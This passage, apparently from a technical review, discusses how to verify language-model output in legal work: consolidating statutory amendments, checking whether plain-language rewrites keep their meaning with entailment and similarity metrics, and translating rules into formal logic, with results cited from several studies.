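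A program that applies amendments must also find all the old words in the original text before it replaces any of them. A sample amendment from the Digital Agency changes a table of contents so that "Article 35" becomes "Article 36", "Article 36" becomes "Article 37", and "Articles 37 and 38" become "Articles 38 and 39". If a program made these changes one after another and replaced every match, the first change would create an extra "Article 36", and the next would turn both into "Article 37".

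Other instructions apply to text that an earlier instruction has already changed. Part II of Silber's French act replaces the words "trade directory" in a paragraph that part I added, and the replacement takes effect later, on 1 January 2023. Each operation therefore has to record which version it applies to. The French Commercial Code has had over 600 versions since 2000.

### Two ways to use a language model

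A language model can write the whole new section, or it can propose operations for an ordinary program to apply.

A model that writes the whole section has to reproduce thousands of characters to change a few, and it can get any of them wrong. It may also rely on its memory of the section instead of the text it was given. *BLT* (2023), a test of basic legal skills, gave models sections of the US Code with a small but significant change and asked for the text of a particular subsection. In 17 of 1,000 cases, Claude 2.1 returned the subsection without the change, presumably because it had seen the original in training.

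Even a sensible correction can make a later amendment go wrong. In Silber's translation, the French article contained the words "Who were not were subject to", a mistake the legislature had made in an earlier amendment. The 2022 act removes the first "were". If a model had corrected the phrase when it applied the earlier amendment, the 2022 instruction would have removed the only "were" left.

When the model only proposes operations, the program copies everything else unchanged. The trusted base then includes this small program but not the model. A person can compare a few lines with the instruction in the amending act, which is much easier than proofreading a section. A program can also check that the new words in each operation appear exactly in the amending act, which catches any the model invented.

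However, the operations must be able to express every change. Huynh needed extra rules for tables, footnotes and lists of definitions. The model may also miss an instruction. A program can detect this by listing the numbered instructions in the amending act and checking that each has an operation, but the list may miss instructions written in running prose.

The two designs can also check each other. One model writes the new section, another proposes operations, and a program applies the operations and compares the result with the first model's text. A person reviews any difference. This costs more and still misses an error that both models make.

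Drafters can use the same comparison in reverse. *KI-gestützte Gesetzgebung*, by Schultz, Pospisil and colleagues, describes LegisLLM, a prototype in which a language model drafts the new wording of a German law. Parliament votes on amending instructions instead of consolidated text, so Schultz and colleagues suggest generating the instructions automatically from the draft. A program could then apply them to the current law and check that the result matches the draft.

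### Checking the operations and the text

The *frame condition* requires that everything an amendment does not touch stays identical. Suppose the old section consists of the text p, then the old words o, then the text q. If the new words are n, the check is:

- old section: p + o + q
- new section: p + n + q

Both p and q have to match character for character. *Evaluation Scheme of Focal Translation for Japanese Partially Amended Statutes* (Yamakoshi, Komamizu and colleagues, 2021) sets a similar requirement for translations. When a statute changes, the translator should change only the expressions that the amendment affects, even if other wording would be just as good.

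The frame condition is one of five checks that an ordinary program can run.

| Check | Requirement | An error it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | The old words occur exactly once at the place named | Section 4 contains "30 days" twice, and the act does not specify which one to change |
| Frame condition | Everything else is identical | "No injury" has become "no serious injury" |
| Cross-references | Every reference leads to an existing provision | Section 7 still refers to section 9, which the act repealed |
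| Dates | The place exists on the day the change takes effect, and changes apply in the right order | A change takes effect after the repeal of the section it amends |
| Reversal | Undoing the operations restores the earlier version | A sentence has disappeared, and no operation removed it |

The match check has to allow for instructions that can have more than one match. An instruction to change a phrase "wherever it occurs" needs at least one match, and an instruction to change "the second occurrence" needs at least two. The check also has to cover the location of each match, since a statute may repeat the same phrase in several sections.

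A cross-reference can point to an existing provision and still be wrong. For example, the Thai Bankruptcy Act once referred to "the two preceding sections". If a legislature inserts a new section just before the one containing such a phrase, the phrase then refers to a different pair of sections. A checker should therefore compare what each reference points to before and after the amendment, and flag any change for a person to review.

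The date check is reliable only if the record it uses is accurate. *Towards Law Versioning*, a French research proposal, mentions a law repealed in 1983 that the French parliament still amended in 2000 and 2016. The official website Légifrance had not marked the law as repealed, so a program that relied on Légifrance would have accepted both amendments.

Reversing an amendment takes information that the amending act may not contain. If the act only states that a subsection is repealed, the program has to save the deleted words to restore them. It also has to record the position of each change, since the new words may occur elsewhere in the section. Reversing a single amendment tests much the same thing as the frame condition, but reversing many lets a program work back from the current text to the original act, which is authoritative.

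A program can also start from the original, apply each amendment in order, and compare the result with the published consolidation. This would expose provisions that nobody adopted. According to *Towards Law Versioning*, the consolidated bylaws of a university near Paris contain an article 26 bis, but the minutes of its governing board record no vote on it. A version rebuilt from the recorded votes would lack that article.

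Neither applying a change nor undoing it reveals a wrong operation. If an amending act replaces "30 days" with "14 days" and the model misreads the new period as "41 days", the program inserts "41 days", and undoing the change still restores "30 days". Comparing the inserted words with the amending act catches this particular error.

### Two amendments that depend on each other

Suppose a second act amends the reporting clause again, replacing "14 days" with "14 working days" from 1 January 2027. The clause contains the words "14 days" only because of the 2025 amendment. The table shows what happens if the system misses that amendment.

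| Stage | Both amendments applied | 2025 amendment missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | "within 30 days" | "within 30 days" |
| From 1 July 2025 | "within 14 days" | "within 30 days" |
| Program looks for "14 days" | One match | No match, so the program stops |
| From 1 January 2027 | "within 14 working days" | No text, and an error report |

The error report lists the section and the missing words, so an editor can search for an earlier act that should have added them. The same check prevents the program from applying either amendment twice, because the first application removes the old words.

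A model that writes the whole section might hide the problem. Given the clause with "30 days" and an instruction to replace "14 days" with "14 working days", it could easily write what the legislature meant, "within 14 working days". The 2027 version would then be correct, but the version for the previous eighteen months would still give operators 30 days instead of 14, and nothing would draw attention to the error.

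Whether the program stops also depends on how the legislature words the second amendment. If the instruction is to insert "working" before "days", the program finds "days" once and produces "within 30 working days". The match check, the frame condition and the reversal all pass, even though the 2025 amendment is missing. The operation can prevent this by including the hash of the version it should be applied to, which contains the 2025 amendment. Someone still has to find out that the 2025 amendment exists, for instance by comparing the system's list of amending acts with the index of the official gazette.

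### Systems before large language models

Prior and colleagues trace automated consolidation to a drafting tool that Timothy Arnold-Moore described in the 1990s. Editors changed the statute directly, and the tool recorded their edits in a form that other programs could apply. The tool helped only with amendments written in it.

In 2008, Ogawa and colleagues extracted operations from published Japanese acts. According to Prior and colleagues, the extraction needed only sixteen patterns and was 99.47% accurate.

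A similar method did much worse in Greece. *Automated analysis of greek legislative texts for version control* (Plessas, Plessas and Garofalakis, 2015) describes how hard it is for citizens to reconstruct the current version of a Greek law. The same team's 2016 system reached 37.1% accuracy, and 59.4% after manual corrections. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the input, since the Japanese system read structured XML and the Greek one read inconsistent PDFs. Greek amendments also vary more in wording.

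For French law, Silber reports that Legistix automates 93% of the consolidation operations that officials used to do by hand. Some of the remaining cases are ambiguous even to people. The percentages for the three systems come from different countries and may not measure the same thing, but all three systems break amendments into operations. Their results show that simple patterns can handle many of these operations when legislatures use standard phrases.

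Huynh converted amendments to vehicle regulations by hand, had a program apply them, and compared the results with versions consolidated by experts at Certivity, a company that works with such regulations. Ordinary replacements, insertions and deletions were easy to automate. But the amending documents also left information implicit, contained unusual cases, and included regulators' mistakes. These problems prevented full automation even when the conversion was perfect.

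Etcheverry and colleagues introduced the first generative model for the task in 2024. It took a French law and an amendment and wrote the complete new text. More than half of the real amendments were too long for it, and it handled only one amendment at a time, as Prior and colleagues point out.

### Consolidating German law with GPT-4.1-mini

The most detailed measurements come from Prior and colleagues, who had a language model apply 908 amendments to four German codes. They collected the daily versions of each code from the website Laws on the Internet from 2019 to 2025 and linked every change to the amending act in the Federal Law Gazette. GPT-4.1 extracted the instructions from the gazette's PDFs. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, then received the old section in XML with an instruction and had to return the complete new section. They prompted it to keep all existing elements exactly as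 they were.

The team also tested 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.79 amendments to the same section, each time starting from its own previous output. An output counted as exact if it matched the published version after a program removed spaces and non-printing characters. The results included only sections with amendments, so unchanged sections could not inflate them.

| Code | Single amendments | Exact | Similarity | Chains | Exact |
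| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3% | 0.956 | 9 | 55.6% |
| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9% | 0.977 | 28 | 28.7% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8% | 0.977 | 37 | 27.0% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2% | 0.990 | 43 | 2.4% |
| All | 908 | 50.3% | 0.978 | 117 | 20.5% |

The drop for chains is roughly what accumulating errors would produce. If each amendment independently has a 50.3% chance of being exactly right, a chain of average length has about a 15% chance of being exactly right.

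The similarity column gives BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the words of two texts and has a maximum of 1. It is almost useless for deciding whether to accept a consolidation because, as with edit distance, one wrong number in a long section barely lowers the score. The Income Tax Act had the highest similarity but by far the fewest exact matches. For chains, the share of exact matches was less than half that for single amendments, but the average similarity, 0.973, was hardly lower.

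A legal expert rated 100 randomly chosen mismatches by the effect each would have if the model's text were the law.

| Rating | Effect | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | Cosmetic, such as punctuation | 13 |
| S1 | Meaning effectively unchanged | 14 |
| S2 | Limited or technical | 24 |
| S3 | Material change, such as a different threshold or exception | 36 |
| S4 | Major change, such as "may" for "must" or a different penalty | 12 |
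| S5 | Might make the provision invalid | 0 |

The ratings add up to 99, and the paper's conclusion gives the three mildest levels a combined 53% instead of 51%, so one or two ratings may be misplaced. Either way, nearly half of the mismatches changed the law materially. If the sample is representative, that is about a quarter of all outputs. A legal publisher could hardly accept 12 S4 errors in every 100 mismatches, though Prior and colleagues describe the number as minimal.

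The expert also judged that 78 of the mismatches would take little work to correct, at most a few sentences in one place. That estimate doesn't include the work of finding the errors, which a publisher without a correct version to compare with would also have to do.

Some of the mismatches came from errors in extracting text from the gazette's multi-column pages. Germany has no official record of every past version of its laws, so Prior and colleagues had to build their own, and the extraction errors affected both these reference versions and the instructions given to GPT-4.1-mini. They attribute much of the poor result on the Income Tax Act to these errors. The 50.3% therefore measures the whole process, from PDF to comparison, and the model may have applied the instructions it received more accurately than that.

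They also left out eight of the 148 gazette documents. Three were too long for the model, and five contained retroactive amendments, which they couldn't check because Laws on the Internet does not correct its earlier versions.

GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025. Current models would almost certainly do better, but no comparable test of one seems to exist. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues still cited these two percentages as evidence that language models often fail to consolidate statutes exactly.

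Prior and colleagues didn't report how many errors were in words that the amendment should have left alone. The frame condition would have caught all such errors, and a program that applies operations would not have made them. None of these studies compared the two designs on the same amendments, so it is unclear how much it helps to have a model propose operations instead of writing the text.

### What can still be wrong

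A model can misread an instruction and still propose an operation that passes every check. Suppose section 4(1) gives operators 30 days to report an incident, and section 4(2) gives the regulator 30 days to reply. An amending act replaces "30 days" with "14 days" in "the provision on reports". If the model chooses section 4(2), every check passes because the old words occur exactly once there, the new words come from the act, nothing else changes, and the operation is reversible. The consolidated text then gives the regulator 14 days to reply and still gives operators 30 days to report. An editor who reads the instruction next to the operation would probably notice the mistake.

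In other cases the instruction really is unclear. If "the provision on reports" could refer to either subsection and the act doesn't show which, a program should not choose one just because it produces a valid text. The editor may find the answer in the parliamentary record, or may have to publish the text with a note. The consolidation should normally reproduce an obvious mistake by the legislature until the legislature corrects it, as with the extra "were" in the French code.

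Some amendments take effect on a day that a minister will choose later, or only once another act is in force. The date field then has to stay empty, and someone has to watch for the decision. If a model fills in a plausible date instead, the operation may pass the date check even though the change might never take effect.

A retroactive amendment changes versions that people have already used. If an act passed in 2027 shortened a deadline with effect from 1 January 2026, the system would have to revise its 2026 version and keep the original, because a court may need to know what the law appeared to be at the time.

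Finally, a correct consolidation can mislead a reader if the amending act limits who the change applies to. Suppose the 2025 act provides that the 14-day deadline applies only to incidents from 1 July onwards. Legislatures often leave such a provision in the amending act, without adding it to the statute. An operator who had an incident on 20 June looks up section 4 on 10 July. The section correctly states "within 14 days", so the operator concludes that the deadline passed on 4 July, but it runs until 20 July.

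## Checking plain-language rewrites

A plain-language rewrite may change every word of the original as long as the duties, permissions and conditions remain the same, whereas a consolidated statute must keep every word that the amendments leave alone. Without a formal definition of legal force, the usual substitute is to require that the original and the rewrite *entail* each other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too.

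### Entailment in both directions

With S for the original and T for the rewrite, the specification has two parts:

- S ⇒ T: everything in the rewrite follows from the original. If this fails, the rewrite has added something.
- T ⇒ S: everything in the original follows from the rewrite. If this fails, the rewrite has lost something.

The table shows the results of both tests on four rewrites of the reporting clause, "An operator must report an incident to the regulator within 30 days, unless the incident caused no injury."

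| Rewrite | S ⇒ T | T ⇒ S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The operator must tell the regulator about an incident within 30 days. This does not apply if the incident injured nobody." | Holds | Holds |
| "An operator may report an incident to the regulator within 30 days, unless the incident caused no injury." | Holds, if "may" only gives permission | Fails: the duty is gone |
| "An operator must report an incident to the regulator in writing within 30 days, unless the incident caused no injury." | Fails: "in writing" is new | Holds |
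| "An operator must report every incident to the regulator within 30 days." | Fails: harmless incidents now need a report | Holds for incidents with injuries |

Replacing "must" with "may" passes the first test because anyone who has to report an incident is also allowed to. A checker that tests only whether the source supports the output, as is usual for single claims in a summary, would accept the change. Leaving out the exception fails this test, which detects additions, because it adds a duty even though it removes words.

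A rewrite can pass both tests and still change the law. One version in the first section was logically equivalent to the original but might have shifted the burden of proof to the regulator.

No program can prove entailment between ordinary English sentences. Checkers instead use an *entailment model*, a neural network trained on labelled pairs of sentences to estimate how likely one is to entail the other. For a two-way check, a program runs the model in both directions and keeps the lower score.

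Large language models have also become good at judging entailment. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026), nine open-weight models voted on whether statements from the Japanese bar exam followed from given articles of the Civil Code. The vote was right for 79 of 82 statements. The exam tests only whether a statement follows from the statute, so the result doesn't show whether the models can detect omissions from a rewrite.

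### Why similarity scores fail

A simpler approach is to measure how similar the two texts are. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The reporting clause has 15 distinct words. The incorrect version with "may" shares 14 of them, out of 16 in total, and scores 14/16 ≈ 0.88. This is more than twice the score of the faithful rewrite in the first row of the table, which shares only 9, out of 24, and scores 9/24 ≈ 0.38.

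Metrics based on embeddings, such as BERTScore, can recognize synonyms. But embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "must" and "may" occur in similar contexts in statutes, so these metrics may miss a change from one to the other. Embeddings had a similar problem with "not" in Koomullil's test of short questions.

Researchers have often checked that these metrics give the highest possible score to a sentence paired with itself and the lowest to a pair of unrelated sentences. Baral (2026) objects in *LEXFLIP* that wording and legal force change together in these pairs, so a metric that only counts shared words passes both checks.

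### Reversing the law with one edit

LexFlip, which Baral released in September 2026, contains 373 French sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, each with one small edit that changes its legal meaning. The edits replace *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") or the reverse, swap the insurer and the insured, remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or change "before" to "after" or "all" to "some". Baral also includes 63 less clear-cut edits, such as "and" for "or", and reports them separately. The wording stays almost the same, with an average Jaccard index of 0.93 between the original and edited sentences. Baral filtered out edits that produced bad French so that a metric could not detect the change from grammatical errors.

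The result for each metric m is its *margin*. S is the original sentence, S′ the edited one and U an unrelated one:

margin = (m(S, S) − m(S, S′)) / (m(S, S) − m(S, U))

A metric has a margin of 1 if it scores a reversed sentence the same as an unrelated one, and 0 if it scores it the same as an identical one. One version of BERTScore averages 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.982 for reversed pairs and 0.193 for unrelated pairs, so its margin is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) ≈ 0.022.

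| Metric | Identical | Reversed | Unrelated | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, edited to original only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment, original to edited only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Jaccard index | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
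| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics ranked the identical pair above the reversed one every time, but their margins, between 0.022 and 0.039, were too small to use. A threshold high enough to reject a score of 0.982 would also reject nearly every genuine rewrite.

Two-way entailment reacted far more strongly, though it was not reliable either. In 6.7% of cases, about 25 sentences, it scored the reversed version at least as high as the original paired with itself. It also gave identical pairs an average score of only 0.784. The usual check requires at least 0.99 for identical pairs, and the model reached that for 1.3% of the sentences, so the check would have excluded the metric that was best at detecting changes in the law.

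Some edits were much harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scorers that Baral tried, the margin was 0.333 for removing a negation, 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten, and only 0.035 for swapping the insurer and the insured.

The language-model judge, a DeepSeek model, rated each pair from 1 to 10 and deducted one point for every legal error. Identical pairs averaged 10.00 and unrelated ones 1.06, but reversed sentences still received 6.69. Baral attributes this to the scoring rules, which count a complete reversal as a single error. The same model's margin rose to 0.687, slightly above two-way entailment, when it was given a short instruction without the list of error types. Turning a duty into a permission scored 4.72, while turning a permission into a duty scored 8.02, although both change the law. The judge seems to have rated how serious each change was instead of whether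 the meaning had changed.

Baral lists several reasons for caution. The edits come from templates, and negations, quantifiers and opposites are common in the data that entailment models learn from, so the 0.670 may partly reflect familiarity with such edits. Baral assumed that each edit changes the law and did not check this with lawyers. The judge results come from a single model. LexFlip also has no harmless paraphrases as a control. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing any targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the meaning. Without this comparison, a low score for reversed sentences might mean only that the metric's score drops after any edit.

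### Errors inside a full rewrite

Other studies suggest that harmless changes lower the scores. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compared six metrics before and after GPT-4o reworded summaries without changing their facts. For summaries of human rights judgments, one metric's scores dropped sharply when the summaries were only paraphrased. Two metrics built on entailment models were steadier, but their scores still changed when summaries were shortened or reworded with logically equivalent negations. Plain-language editors often make such changes, for instance when they remove a double negative like the one in the reporting clause.

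Added explanations also cause problems for two-way entailment checks. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the year he published *The Origin of Species*. An entailment model's score for 1,000 such pairs, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291. Under a strict specification, the low score is correct because the year is an addition. But good plain-language texts often include examples and explanations, and a two-way check would flag all of them.

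Rewording can also hide a real error. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) planted one change in each of 80 English passages on general topics, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged each passage with only that change, and also a version in which another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the text as having the same meaning.

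| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, judge has a checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

These judges are fairly small models, and stronger ones would probably miss fewer edits. But a judge that catches every isolated edit may miss a quarter of the same edits in a full rewrite, so results on tests like LexFlip probably overstate how well judges work in real use. In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it in the reworded passage, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

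The checklist was a few sentences long. It required the judge to check every qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist matched. It nearly eliminated false acceptances for three of the four judges. Its effect on false rejections is unclear, because the test contained no correct full rewrites. The only correct texts were original passages with a heading added, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 of those when using the checklist.

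### When lawyers disagree

All these tests assume that someone knows whether two texts have the same legal meaning. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had five law students judge this for 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms that GPT-4-turbo had simplified. The students rated how well each version kept the legal details and exceptions. They first classed each version as accurate (7 to 10 points), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). Then they deducted a point from the top of that range for each invention, omission, inconsistent term or factual mismatch. The resulting collection is called FrJUDGE.

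Even a common synonym can introduce an error into a legal text. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" can extend a clause to bicycles.

Any two students gave the same rating only 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. Baral points out that this version of alpha treats the gap between 9 and 10 as being as bad as the gap between 1 and 10. The version for ordered scales gives 0.325, which is still low. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Three of the students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how strict to be.

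Beauchemin and colleagues trained a small model, JudgeBERT, to predict the students' average rating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with that average, while Baral estimates that one student's ratings correlate with the average of the other four at only 0.597. But an average of 7.61 and 4.34 describes neither group, and a model can predict it well without understanding the law. Baral found that the difference in length between the two texts had a correlation of 0.641 with the average rating, higher than any similarity or entailment metric. Shorter versions tend to leave more out, and the students deducted points for omissions. On LexFlip, the same length measure had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of all.

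Baral did not run JudgeBERT on LexFlip, and JudgeBERT's correlation with the ratings doesn't show whether it would detect a change from "must" to "may". It passed the checks with identical and unrelated sentences only after Beauchemin and colleagues added such pairs to its training data.

Raters can also give a model a high accuracy score despite finding many errors in its output. In Le (2026), *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, law students gave Claude 3 Opus the highest accuracy score, 4.71 out of 5, for its explanations of Vietnamese laws. They also marked 196 errors in its 120 explanations, including 41 misinterpretations of legal terms. Grok-1 had a lower score, 4.39, but fewer than half as many errors.

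The students in Quebec saw each clause without the rest of the contract, and better instructions might have brought the two groups closer together. But most of the students were reluctant to call any two texts equivalent, so Beauchemin and colleagues defined the top score to mean only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". They argue that the only complete test would be in court.

A panel of lawyers therefore cannot support an unqualified claim that two texts mean the same thing, and neither can a metric trained on the lawyers' ratings. Kaliutau suggests looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. This narrower question is easier to settle, because if a reviewer finds an incident that an operator must report under one version but not the other, colleagues can check that example however strict they are in general. Such an incident serves as a counterexample,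 like those from Alive2. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because nobody can check every possible incident.

### Rewriting instructions for injections

Technical instructions leave less to interpretation than insurance clauses, but rewriting them causes the same problems. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 guidelines that British nurses use to prepare and give injectable medicines. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 20% of the subsections, an addition in 5% and a change of meaning in 12%. GPT-4 had changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) in one place and the concentration unit "mg/mL" to "mg" in another.

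The 20 guidelines nevertheless had BERTScores between 0.88 and 0.96. For comparison, Jones and colleagues cite an average of 0.815 for pairs of professional translations of the same sentence. As with the reporting clause, texts with serious errors scored higher than independent versions that were presumably correct.

The prompt had also told GPT-4 to keep the similarity above 0.9, but GPT-4 could not calculate it, and three guidelines fell below that level. The team caused some omissions itself by instructing the model to remove the size of infusion bags.

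The three pharmacists mostly found different errors. In 65% of cases, only one of them noticed the problem. All three agreed on only eight omissions, and on no additions or changes of meaning. Models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer such mistakes, but pharmacists will not have become better at spotting them.

Engineering requirements are regular enough for a program to compare field by field. In *IDRAAK*, Ahir (2026) extracted the modal verb, numbers, units, conditions and exceptions from 300 artificial requirements and 890 variants of them. Of the variants, 748 had a changed meaning and 142 were harmless paraphrases, a control that LexFlip lacks. The field comparison detected changed meanings with an F1 score of 0.898, but a program that rejected every variant would have scored 0.913 because so few were harmless. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, scored 0.983 after seeing six worked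 examples. All the variants came from templates, and real rewrites would be less regular.

### Certifying or ranking

None of these methods is sound, so none can certify a rewrite. The entailment model missed some reversed sentences, and the judges missed errors they had caught in simpler settings. Baral concludes that a metric unable to distinguish *doit* from *peut* must not decide whether a clause is safe to publish, and recommends using automatic scores only to rank clauses for human review.

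*ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites software requirements and displays two similarity scores next to each result. The user decides whether to accept the rewrite, because a high score cannot rule out an inserted negation or a changed number. Ten practitioners rated the rewrites 4.2 out of 5 for preserving meaning, which reflects their impression rather than the number of errors.

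Similarity is a poor basis even for ranking. If reviewers start with the least similar texts, they will read the faithful version of the reporting clause (0.38) long before the unfaithful one with "may" (0.88). Two-way entailment scores, or the verdicts of a judge with a checklist, should put more of the errors near the top. But if an office reads only the top of the list and publishes the rest unread, it is relying on the ranking to certify those clauses as correct.

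Exact checks can save reviewers some work. Jones and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program, not an instruction in the prompt, to confirm that every medicine is still there and in the right order. Comparing units would have caught the missing "/mL". A program can also find each "must", "may", "unless" and "not" in the original and show it beside the corresponding sentence of the rewrite. The reviewer still has to decide whether the meaning is the same, but no longer has to search for the places where it is most likely to have changed.

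## Checking translations of rules into logic and code

An entailment model can only estimate whether a rewrite follows from a statute. If both texts were in formal logic, a solver could prove whether it does, as Alive2 does for compiled code. Legal prose lacks formal semantics, so several projects use a language model to translate a rule into logic or code once. Experts can review this formalization before anyone uses it. When a chatbot answers a question about the rule, a model translates the answer too, and a solver checks whether it follows from the formalization. Solver errors are rare, so most of the risk is in the two translations.

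### Two readings of one deadline

The reporting clause leaves open when its 30 days begin. Suppose one model counts from the incident and another from the day someone discovered the injury:

```
A:  injury → report_day ≤ incident_day + 30
B:  injury → report_day ≤ discovery_day + 30
```

To compare them, a solver searches for values that make one formula true and the other false. Nobody can discover an injury before the incident that caused it, so A and B disagree exactly when

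`injury and incident_day + 30 < report_day ≤ discovery_day + 30`

The solver returns one set of values that fits, and a person or a model can turn it into a story. A crate hits a worker on 1 March. The worker feels fine, but on 20 March a doctor finds a cracked rib, and the operator reports the incident on 10 April. The report is late under A, which sets the deadline at 31 March, but on time under B, which sets it at 19 April.

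A lawyer can discuss this case without reading either formula. Under A, an operator who learns of an injury after 40 days has already missed the deadline. Under B, an operator can gain time by not looking for injuries. The solver can show that A and B differ in this case, but a person has to weigh these arguments.

### Checking a formula against a grammar

For simple sentences, a program can work out the possible meanings by fixed rules and compare them with the model's translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, do this with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. "Every student saw a teacher" has two readings, depending on whether all the students saw the same teacher:

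- ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ saw(x, y)))
- ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → saw(x, y)))

FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if a solver proves it equivalent to at least one reading of the sentence. It rejects the formula if it has checked every reading it supports and none matches. Otherwise it abstains. The verdict does not rely on a language model. Allowing several readings matters because, in an audit that Clark and Katz cite, up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate translation.

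Clark and Katz had three small language models translate sentences from four test collections. They compared FOL-Proof with language models that judged the translations directly and with methods that translated the formulas back into English. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct translations accepted and the share of wrong translations rejected, excluding abstentions.

| Collection | FOL-Proof: accuracy | FOL-Proof: balanced accuracy | Best other method: balanced accuracy |
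| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFaithCheck | 99.7% | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.4% |
| RuleTaker | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.9% |
| ProofWriter | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |

Clark and Katz built LongFaithCheck to be difficult. A separate test on it used 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 with one planted error. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 correctly, while the best direct judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. All the judges were small models from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well current large models would do.

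The perfect score on ProofWriter covers only sentences that FOL-Proof supports. When Clark and Katz gave it correct translations of all 8,049 sentences, it abstained on 22% of them. They also used it to filter logic puzzles, requiring every sentence of a puzzle to pass. All the resulting answers were right, but they covered only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the collection.

Most of the remaining errors involve readings that the grammar allows but people don't normally intend. For example, "Some valve is not open" could be read as "It is not the case that some valve is open", which means that every valve is closed. FOL-Proof accepted several translations based on such readings.

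FOL-Proof can also help a model correct its translation. Of 500 rejected formulas, the model fixed 4.8% when it just tried again, 22.8% when it was given a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when it was shown the closest permitted readings, although in that last case it could largely copy the answer.

These sentences are very unlike those in statutes. A typical ProofWriter rule is that anyone who is luminous and admires the otter is not placid. FOL-Proof does not support "must", "may", most expressions of time, or many relative clauses. The reporting clause contains both "must" and "within 30 days", so FOL-Proof could not certify any translation of it. Long sentences are also a problem because they can have thousands of grammatical analyses. Even a complete grammar would not settle when the 30 days begin, because both readings of the deadline have the same grammatical structure.

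### Translating back into prose

In a *round trip*, a model translates the formula back into English, and a program or a person compares the result with the source. This works for any kind of sentence, but a model that misunderstood the rule when writing the formula may repeat the mistake when translating it back. The English can also leave out a choice made in the formula. If a model turns formula A back into "within 30 days", the text matches the clause, so nobody notices that the formula counts the days from the incident.

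Automatic round trips did badly in Clark and Katz's tests. One method translated each LongFaithCheck formula into English and back into logic, then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. It rejected 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones.

Round trips are more useful when a person reads the English. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that works out which requests a cloud system's access rules allow and describes them in readable form. On the hardest part of a reviewing task, these descriptions raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%. A legal version could use fixed templates instead of a model. Formula A would then read "If there was an injury, the report day is at most 30 days after the incident day", which makes it obvious that the 30 days run from the incident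 day.

### Comparing independent formalizations

Most legal provisions have no correct formalization to compare a new one with. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, instead compare several new ones with each other. They used ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Their method has four steps:

1. Nine language models each turn the provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, joined by "and", "or" and negation, that leads to one legal result.
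2. Claude Opus 4.6 decides which conditions in the nine trees are the same.
3. For each pair of trees, a solver lists the smallest combinations of facts that make them give different results.
4. Claude turns a selection of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate this with an invented rule. An organization may keep personal data if it has a legal basis, but must delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has requested erasure. The rule has neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b). Write b for the legal basis, p for the expired period and e for the request. The organization may keep the data if:

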